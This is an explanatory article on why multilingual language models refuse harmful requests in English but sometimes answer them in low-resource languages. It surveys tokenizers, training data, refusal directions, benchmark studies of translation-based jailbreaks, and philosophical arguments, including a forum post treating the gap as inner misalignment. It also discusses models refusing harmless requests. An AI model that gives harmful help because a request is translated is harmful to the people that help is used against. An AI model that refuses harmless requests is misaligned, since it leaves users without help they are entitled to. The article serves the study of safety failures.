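# Do multilingual language models understand concepts across languages? The evidence from refusals that fail in translation

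## How a language model handles many languages and learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most current models are multilingual, so a single network can answer questions in English, Hindi, Swahili and dozens of other languages. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Since 2023, researchers have documented models that refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with little text on the internet. Some conclude that such a model never acquired a concept of harm and only reacts to certain kinds of English sentences. Others think the model has the concept, but that the concept fails to trigger the refusal.

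### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word, and replaces each token with a number. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of all possible tokens, before they train the model. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists vocabularies ranging from about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 (2025).

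Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, run it on the phrase "she shakes shoes". The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, so "sh" becomes a token. The second merge joins the space to "sh", and the third joins "e" to "s". These three merges cut the phrase from 16 tokens to 9.

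Tokens are chosen only by frequency, so the sample of text determines which languages' words become tokens. English usually dominates the sample. Common English words therefore end up as single tokens, while a word in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, may be split into characters or even bytes. Splitting into bytes produces even more tokens in some scripts, because the standard encoding stores an English letter as one byte and an Amharic character as three.

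To measure the effect, researchers take the same text in two languages and divide one token count by the other. Churchill and Skiena did this with 997 translated sentences per language. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Hindi needed 7.5 times as many tokens as English. With the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Hindi needed only 1.6 times as many, but Amharic still needed 5.9 times as many. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used the same tokenizer on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reported ratios of 6.8 for Amharic, 3.1 for Yoruba and 1.4 for Swahili. The choice of tokenizer can affect the ratio more than the choice of text. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared six tokenizers of widely used 2026 models and found ratios from 2.4 to 14.3 for Khmer, the language of Cambodia.

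*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) attributed such differences to unbalanced training data for the tokenizer, but only as a hypothesis, because OpenAI had not published the details. Serval tested this in a small controlled experiment. Tokenizers trained only on English text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens for French as for English. When a quarter of the training text was French, the ratio fell to 1.17. The experiment covered only two languages, far fewer than a commercial vocabulary has to serve, but it shows that the ratio depends on the mix of languages in the training text.

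A language with little text does not always have a high ratio. Swahili has very little text on the web, yet in Câmara's measurements its ratio is 1.4, close to the 1.3 for French, probably because it uses the Latin alphabet. This distinction will matter when considering whether heavy splitting of words interferes with the recognition of harm.

### Pretraining on unequal amounts of text

In pretraining, the first and longest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This requires no dictionary or translations. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns from Russian text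 can affect how it processes Tamil.

The amount of pretraining text varies enormously between languages. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in a mid-2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish and 0.7% for Persian, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, puts Khmer at 0.009%. Combining the two sources gives roughly 4,500 English pages for every Khmer page. The distribution is also very uneven among other languages. In FineWeb2, a large web collection that excludes English, Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents and all African languages together less than 0.5%, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

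Developers can change each language's share of the training data, within limits. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the English share in training runs of 100 billion tokens. Bengali got 1.0% of the tokens when English got 50%, and 0.2% when English got 90%. "Little text" always means little compared with English. In the 90% run, Bengali had about 200 million tokens and English had 90 billion.

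### Resource tiers

Researchers sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource tiers by how much text is available for training. Companies seldom publish their pretraining mixes, so most studies have to use a stand-in. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use each language's share of Common Crawl:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study |
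|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Mid-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The same language can get different labels in different studies. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and counts Bengali as mid-resource, but MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test requests, counts it as low-resource. *M-GATE* deliberately departs from web shares. It puts Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) in its top tier and Czech (1.15%) in the second, on the grounds that the leading AI companies invest in Korean and Arabic but not in Czech. This is reasonable for some purposes, but it measures something other than the amount of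 text. Aziz and colleagues themselves call Common Crawl share a coarse proxy.

### Safety training

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a harmful question, the model may well continue with an answer, because answers often follow questions on the web. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

One common method trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such pairs for 12 European languages, with more than 4,000 harmful requests in each. Every request comes with a refusal, marked as preferred, and a harmful answer, marked as rejected. Training must also include harmless requests, or the model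 may start refusing ordinary questions. For this reason, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, build harmful and harmless requests from the same sentence template, so that only the words in a few slots differ.

Most of the available examples are in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English only. Part of the reason is that safety research focuses on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. Neuwinger and colleagues also describe several practical obstacles. Native speakers willing to write and judge harmful requests are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation of English examples misses local ones,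 such as an extremist movement or a slur that only people in one country would recognise. And when researchers ask a well-trained model to translate harmful requests, it often refuses.

Public datasets give an incomplete picture because companies have their own data, but company disclosures also suggest that safety training covers fewer languages than the models support. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight supported languages and states that pretraining covered more, but that Meta did not tune the model for safety in the others. None of the six low-resource languages in the table above is among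 the eight.

So a model can have seen Khmer in pretraining but never a refusal in Khmer. Whether it refuses in Khmer then depends on how much the English examples of refusals affect its behavior in Khmer.

### Activations and directions

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone how far that effect spread, so they also look at the numbers inside the model. The model converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates every list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of a request because every earlier word can influence it.

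An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies. The standard way to find one is to subtract one average from another. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a researcher recorded them for two harmful requests, A and B, and two harmless ones, C and D:

| Request | Activation | Score |
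|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| B (harmful) | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| C (harmless) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| D (harmless) | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

The harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is how far its activation lies along this direction, which for A is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Aziz and colleagues compute their harmfulness direction the same way from real activations in the ten high-resource languages, then apply it to requests in the other thirteen. Some studies call a direction computed this way a refusal direction.

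### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. The score above becomes a basic probe when combined with a threshold of 3.7, halfway between the two averages. A proper test of this probe uses requests that played no part in finding the direction.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three new harmful requests score 6, 4 and 2, and two harmless ones score 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

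AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 3 from all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but then no harmful request reaches the threshold of 3.7, which two reached before. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests well in a language where a fixed threshold would miss nearly all the harmful ones.

The result also depends on which harmless requests go into the test. If all the harmful requests mention weapons and all the harmless ones mention cooking, a high AUROC might reflect only the difference in vocabulary.

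### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, because the researcher trains the probe and it can pick up anything in the activation that correlates with harm. For the four requests in the table, the direction separates harmful from harmless perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But suppose that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number of the activation is above 4.5. This model refuses B and answers A, although A has the highest score. The information about harm is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it, but it does not determine whether the model refuses.

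A causal test shows more directly what the model uses. Researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can remove a direction, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, or add some amount of it. When Aziz and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction at a middle layer, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages nearly vanished in Qwen2.5-7B and fell below 15% in the two other models. Refusal in those languages therefore depends on something along that direction.

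Causal tests also have limits. In the made-up model, removing the direction turns B into (2.4, −1.8), and the model no longer refuses. Adding one unit of the direction turns A into (4.6, 5.8), and the model refuses. Both tests succeed, yet the unaltered model still answers A. A successful test shows that a direction can change refusal, but not that it was strong enough to do so in the case that failed. A large addition may also push the activation to values that no real request would produce.

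Aziz and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recognise a harmful request looks the same from the outside as one that recognises it but doesn't refuse, because both answer. If a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request in Khmer, it might lack the concept of harm, enough Khmer to apply that concept, or a working connection between the concept and refusal.

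## How refusal rates differ between languages

Researchers measure how often refusals fail by giving a model the same harmful requests in several languages. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The compliance rate, which many studies call the "attack success rate" or "jailbreak success rate", is the share it answers. The refusal gap is the difference in refusal rate between two languages. A person or another language model has to judge which answers count as harmful.

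### The first measurements

The gap became widely known in October 2023, when *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English but nearly half of them in low-resource languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Later work usually quotes a figure of 79%, which is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of several low-resource languages. Adding more languages can raise this figure but not lower it. The rate in each high- and mid-resource language stayed below 15%. The rates in Hmong and Guarani were lower than in Zulu, but only because many of GPT-4's answers were too unclear to classify.

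*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in each of ten languages, and tested ChatGPT on it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, summarises the main MultiJail result as a roughly threefold risk of harmful content in low-resource languages compared with high-resource ones. The risk also depended on the subject, and ChatGPT did unusually badly on requests about weapons in Bengali and drugs in Thai.

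*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, and found all of them much less safe outside English. They were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Japanese has a large share of the text on the web, so even in 2023 the amount of web text in a language did not fully predict where refusals would fail.

### Recent models

AI companies often publish a system card, a report of test results, when they release a model. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven languages are high- or mid-resource by Common Crawl share, so the result doesn't cover the languages in which GPT-4 did worst. It also may not hold for later models.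 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls that model's safety results "mixed" compared with those of Claude Mythos 5.

The *AIR-BENCH Live* benchmark (July 2026) compares 14 models from different companies. It scores each model from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, on 670 requests in each of four languages, including English. The published results compare English with the average of all four languages, which understates the difference because that average includes English. The last column below averages only the other three languages.

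| Model | English | All four languages | Other three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Among the models without perfect scores, the average score is about 0.04 lower outside English. This drop is small compared with the differences between models, and DeepSeek V3.2 is slightly safer outside English. The test is too easy to show whether the two models with perfect scores have a gap between languages.

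### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may answer more harmful requests in Javanese than in English because it has trouble with Javanese in general, or because a handful of requests get unusual responses in Javanese. If two studies disagree about the size of the gap, one may have used a weaker model or more borderline requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* The Stanford team borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it is used to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time.

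Researchers put the MultiJail requests to 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. They sent each request to every configuration ten times, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as safe.

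The probability of a safe answer is then

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general safety | model |
| δ | how much safer or less safe the model is in this language | model and language |
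| β | how hard the request is to refuse in English | request |
| γ | how much harder the language makes requests in general | language |
| τ | the residue, meaning any extra difficulty of this request in this language | request and language |
| α | how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones | request |

Suppose a hypothetical model has θ = 1 and a request has β = 0 and α = 2. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. If δ is −0.1 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(1.4), or 0.80. This modest drop applies to every request of the same kind. If this request also has a residue τ of 0.7, the probability falls to σ(0), or 0.50. A plain compliance rate would average the two drops together.

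The formula alone does not determine the values, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili request leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests that behaved much the same in every language and held their residues close to zero. For the other 275, they used a statistical assumption that pulls a residue towards zero unless there is clear evidence against it. The choice of the 40 requests is a weak point. In simulations, it worked well when residues were as often negative as positive, but it did worse than picking at random when half of the requests had residues that all had the same sign. The actual data lie between these cases, with 59% of residues positive.

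Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to data from all but one language, then predicted which answers in the missing language would be safe. The AUROC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.70 for a prediction based only on each model's overall safety. Models therefore tend to answer largely the same requests in different languages, so much of what refusals respond to is preserved in translation.

### Models that fail most in English

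Compliance was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek, and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 overstates how widespread the finding is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. With one standard setting per model, the finding holds for six of 16 models. The four DeepSeek configurations are all one model, which complies with about 3% of requests, and this leaves little room for differences between languages. The effect is large only in Grok, whose configurations together answered 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the Grok versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

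Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok looks safer in Bengali only because it understands less. They used another model to flag answers that showed a failure to understand the language, which were about 4% of Grok's answers in Javanese and under 1% in English. Removing the flagged answers changed the compliance rates by less than one percentage point. The team also read 300 request-and-answer pairs from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages.

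The pattern also appeared with requests from the *All Languages Matter* dataset, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism. Companies may have trained their models towards different balances of helpfulness and safety. Another possibility is that the requests work best in English because English speakers wrote them, but that should affect all models about equally, and the reversal varies by company.

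Low-resource languages still cause some trouble, despite the English result. In Javanese, 44% of the 275 requests had a residue large enough to stand out from the general effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on some of the ten tries and answered it on others. A model that refuses a request half the time is presumably reacting to something in it, though this could be the wording as easily as the harm.

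### Mistranslated and misplaced requests

Most multilingual safety tests are translated from English. A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a grader may then mark a reasonable answer as a failure. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translations for Zhang and colleagues. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

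Such errors can greatly affect individual results. Translations of the request about hot-wiring a car account for seven of the 15 largest residues in the study. They also inflate the finding that residues are highest for theft.

Across all requests, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in residues (the square of their correlation, which was about −0.10). Translation could still explain more than 1% of the refusal gap. If translations into Javanese were uniformly poor, most of the effect would appear in γ, the difficulty of the language, and little of it in the residues. Similarly, requests that took more tokens relative to English did not have larger residues (the correlation was 0.01), but splitting words into many tokens could still make a whole language harder.

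Even a translation with a perfect score may mean something different to its reader. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 requests with perfect translation scores and very large residues, and the speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 requests mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Five sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a plausible factor. The speakers looked only at outliers, so nobody knows how many ordinary requests would show the same mismatch.

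Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise report that translation preserves some kinds of harm almost intact but distorts or removes others. Translated tests also miss local harms, as translated training examples do. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and concluded that the available tools often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm.

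The evidence does not clearly show that translated tests understate the danger. Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated requests with versions adapted to each country. Adapting the requests lowered the compliance rate for five of seven leading models on one benchmark and for six of seven on another. It raised the rate for a few models, including Apertus-8B. Perhaps local names and details make a threat easier for some models to recognise.

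### Low-resource languages in late 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested only three languages that they class as low-resource. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each language, it measured how often a model gave unsafe answers to requests it had handled safely in English. For example, if a model gives safe answers to 80 of 100 requests in English, and unsafe answers to 24 of those 80 in Khmer, its rate for Khmer is 30%. The ten models' average rates across the languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

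These rates are far higher than most of those in the Stanford study, but the measure leaves out requests that a model answers in English and refuses in other languages, so it would not show a pattern like Grok's. It can also be well above zero when there is no gap between languages. For example, if a model gave unsafe answers at random one time in five in every language, it would still give unsafe answers in Khmer to one in five of the requests it had handled safely in English.

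Refusal rates were highest in certain language families, and the order of the families was broadly similar in all ten models. But the translations also tended to fail in these languages, so the order may partly reflect bad translations. It is harder to attribute the differences between models in this pattern to translation, because all the models received the same translations. Migone found that these differences remained after every control. The ranking of the models is much less reliable, because nine of the ten changed places when Migone switched between three ways of calculating the same rate from the same answers.

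Migone works at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has an interest in showing that models lack it. In an earlier presentation, Welo Data (2026) reported that the share of unsafe answers on hate and discrimination was below 10% in English but between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

A much smaller test comes from an independent researcher. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in six languages. A classifier labelled the answers:

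| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

Outside English, 35 of the 375 answers were unsafe (9.3%). Gaikwad calculates a 0.13% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap with English, but the calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. A simpler check is to compare one language at a time with English. In Swahili, eight requests got a worse answer than in English and none got a better one. If language made no difference, this would be like eight coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because most of the unsafe answers came from a group of only 25 requests and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers.

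Gaikwad points out that 9.3% is far below the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that safety training has improved since. It may well have, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure counts every request that got a harmful answer in at least one low-resource language. Counted that way, Gaikwad's five languages would give between 13% and 47%, depending on how often the same request got unsafe answers in more than one language. The models compared also come from different companies.

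Other tests of open models also had mixed results. In experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 0% to 13.7% after translation. The Llama model in their comparison did worst in English, the opposite of Gaikwad's result. The choice of requests, model version and grader can apparently reverse the gap between languages.

### Different events behind the same number

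Several quite different events can change a compliance rate:

| What happens | Effect on the compliance rate |
|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the request and replies with something irrelevant | Usually lowers it |
| The translation has made the request harmless, and the model answers | Can raise it |
| The model tries to help, but its answer is useless | Raises or lowers it, depending on the grading rules |
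| The grader misjudges the answer | Raises or lowers it |
| The model understands the request and gives harmful help | Raises it |

Misunderstanding can be very common in weaker models. *MSTS* (2025), a test that combines images with text, labels answers "safe by accident" when they are safe because the model did not understand the request. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave such answers 5.0% of the time in English and 47.8% of the time in ten other languages. Its rate of unsafe answers was also higher in those languages, at 7.5% compared with 3.0% in English, and might have been higher still if the model had understood more. GPT-4o's rate of accidentally safe answers was 7.0% both in English and in the other languages. *The Language Barrier* reports that text-only models also gave more unsafe and more irrelevant answers in lower-resource languages. Improving a model's Yoruba could therefore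 raise its compliance rate without changing how it treats harm.

A model can understand a request and still give a useless answer, which makes refusal rates harder to compare. Gaikwad dropped 25 of the original 100 requests, all of which asked for copyrighted text. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its lower rate in Yoruba reflected a lack of skill. To separate such cases, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) has a grader mark each answer separately for refusal, for deflection because of the language, and for lack of ability. The grader also rates how usable any harmful content is, from 0 to 3.

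Graders also make mistakes, and more often in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI graders on 9,450 answers. The graders disagreed about whether an answer was safe 9.5% of the time in English and 16.0% of the time in Javanese. For one configuration of GPT-4o mini, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude as the grader raised the measured compliance rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. A three-point shift matters little next to Grok's gap, but it could create or hide a gap in a model that rarely answers harmful requests.

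Sometimes answering is the right response. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English requests looked, and it rated 45 as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses this request in Thai and answers it in English looks safer in Thai, although the English response is better. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore also report how often models refuse the harmless requests in their matched pairs, because a low compliance rate means little if the model also refuses ordinary questions.

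## The argument from failed refusals to missing understanding

Some people argue that if a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu, it never understood what was wrong with the request. Refusal rates measure behavior, and whether they support this conclusion depends on what it takes to understand a concept. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree widely about that.

### Four levels of understanding

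The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes concepts from conceptions. A concept is a mental representation of something, such as birds, that a thinker can combine with others in deliberate thought. A conception is the information the thinker uses to recognise birds and reason about them, for example that they have feathers. Someone can have a concept even if their conception is badly mistaken. A person who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, for instance, still has the concept of arthritis. So a few errors, even strange ones, do not show that a concept is missing. The evidence needed to show that depends on how much one requires for having a concept.

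The least demanding test is whether a model can sort requests. A model passes if, for example, it refuses to write a threatening letter to a neighbour but agrees to write a letter of complaint. Passing shows little on its own, because a filter that blocks every message containing the word "threatening" would sort these two requests equally well. People can also sort things without having concepts of them. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds r and l, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this does not require a representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thinking.

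A harder test is whether a model sorts requests correctly however they are worded. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as the basic form of understanding. In their view, to understand something is to see connections, so a model has conceptual understanding when one internal representation connects many different descriptions of the same thing. Their main example is a feature, a component of the model's activations that responds to one identifiable thing. Researchers found one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They also checked that it reaches its highest values only for that bridge, since otherwise it might be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. A supposed feature for harm would need the same check, since it might instead be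 a feature for weapons, responding as strongly to a history essay about them as to a request for help using one.

Drawing the right inferences is harder still. Anyone who understands "bachelor" can work out that a bachelor is unmarried, and anyone who understands why a threatening letter to a neighbour is harmful can work out that the neighbour may be frightened, or that the same letter would be fine in a novel. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement, the generality constraint, in 1982. Someone who can think that one thing has a property must also be able to think that other things have it, and that the first thing has other properties, for a reasonable range of things and properties. For example, a person who can think that a letter is harmful and that a recipe is popular must be able to think that the recipe is harmful.

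Evans's generality constraint helps explain why failed refusals look like strong evidence against understanding. Suppose a model judges a threatening letter to be harmful when the request is in English, and can follow the same request in Khmer well enough to summarise it, but cannot judge the Khmer request to be harmful. The model can then apply its notion of harm only to things described in English, so by Evans's standard it lacks a full concept of harm.

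But philosophers disagree about how wide the range of combinations must be. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, and *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes considerable debate about what the constraint should require. The constraint also concerns what someone is able to think, which may differ from what they do think on a given occasion.

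The most demanding test is whether the concept guides action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists decision-making among the processes for which concepts are crucial. Beckmann and Queloz likewise draw on theories that require a representation to play a causal role in behaviour. The bridge feature meets this condition, because Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum.

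But a concept that can guide action need not always do so. A fraudster may understand fraud better than any of the victims and still commit it. Much of the disagreement about failed refusals is over whether acting on a concept is part of understanding it.

### The objection that text cannot teach meaning

Some researchers doubt that language models understand anything at all. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intention. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus is brilliant at spotting patterns and learns to predict one speaker's replies well enough to impersonate that speaker in small talk. But when the other speaker is chased by a bear and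 asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Their argument covers only systems trained just to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from data that include more than form, such as labels stating how two sentences are related. Safety training arguably provides such information, since it marks one response to a request as better than another. Models have also become far better at practical questions since December 2019, when Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" This improvement weakens the prediction that a system trained only on text would reveal its lack of understanding,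 although their definition of meaning could still be right.

The octopus argument applies to English as much as to Khmer. If it is correct, models lack the concept of harm in every language, whether or not their refusals fail in some of them. Anyone who treats the refusal gap as evidence of missing understanding must therefore be using a less demanding notion of understanding, one that a model could in principle satisfy in English.

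### The four premises

People who infer missing understanding from failed refusals seldom spell out the steps. The inference needs four premises:

1. Recognition: whoever has the concept of a harmful request recognises one in any language they understand.
2. Refusal: a model trained to refuse what it recognises as harmful will refuse it.
3. Comprehension: the model understands the request, since it answers it.
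4. Gap: the model answers in one language what it refuses in another.

The conclusion is that the model lacks the concept and has learned a surface pattern of wording, script or sentence form that tends to accompany harmful requests.

Suppose a model refuses to write a threatening letter in English but writes it in Khmer. Writing the letter shows that the model understands the Khmer request. If it also has the concept of a harmful request, it recognises this request as harmful and should refuse. It wrote the letter, so either it lacks the concept or one of the argument's premises is false.

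Even if all four premises are true, the last part of the conclusion does not follow. A model without a general concept of harmful requests might have a narrower one that covers only requests in English. This concept could apply to harmful requests however they were worded in English and support all the right inferences. It would then be much more than a surface pattern, even though it would fail in Khmer.

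Learned patterns of English wording also cannot explain why models sometimes refuse harmful requests in other languages. In Gaikwad's small test, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 67 of the 75 harmful requests in Swahili. Some of those answers may have been safe only because the model misunderstood the request. But if it had learned only what harmful requests look like in English, it should have done much worse.

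### A rule understood but not adopted

A February 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, comes close to the four-premise argument but reaches a different conclusion. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues against the optimistic view that capable models will learn human values more or less by themselves because their training data are full of them. Its author argues that the rule against helping people cause serious harm should be one of the easiest to learn. The rule is simple and appears throughout the training data, safety training reinforces it, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it. Yet people keep finding ways to make models break it, including translation. The author writes that any human who understood the rule would recognise a recipe for a nerve agent as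 harmful in both English and Zulu.

The author grants that the model "likely understood the rule" and concludes that it failed to adopt it, so this is not an argument that models lack the concept. On this view, safety training taught the model to respond to narrow cues that accompanied harm in the training examples and are often absent elsewhere. The author calls this inner misalignment, meaning that the goal a model acquires differs from the one its developers trained it to pursue. An employee might similarly know that the company forbids bribes but turn them down only when the expense form has a question about them. Of the four premises, the author accepts recognition, comprehension and the gap, and rejects the premise that recognition leads to refusal.

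The post offers little evidence that models know people would disapprove of their answers. The author reasons that a model that has read the internet should be able to guess this, and adds that models apparently know it even while they answer. The author also writes that models "still don't get it", which fits missing understanding better than a failure to adopt a rule.

Some replies to the LessWrong post discuss how much a failure proves. One commenter thinks it is more accurate to say that alignment is imperfect, and asks how perfect it needs to be. This is a reasonable response to a gap as small as the one Gaikwad measured. A model with such a small gap is hard to describe as either having the concept or lacking it.

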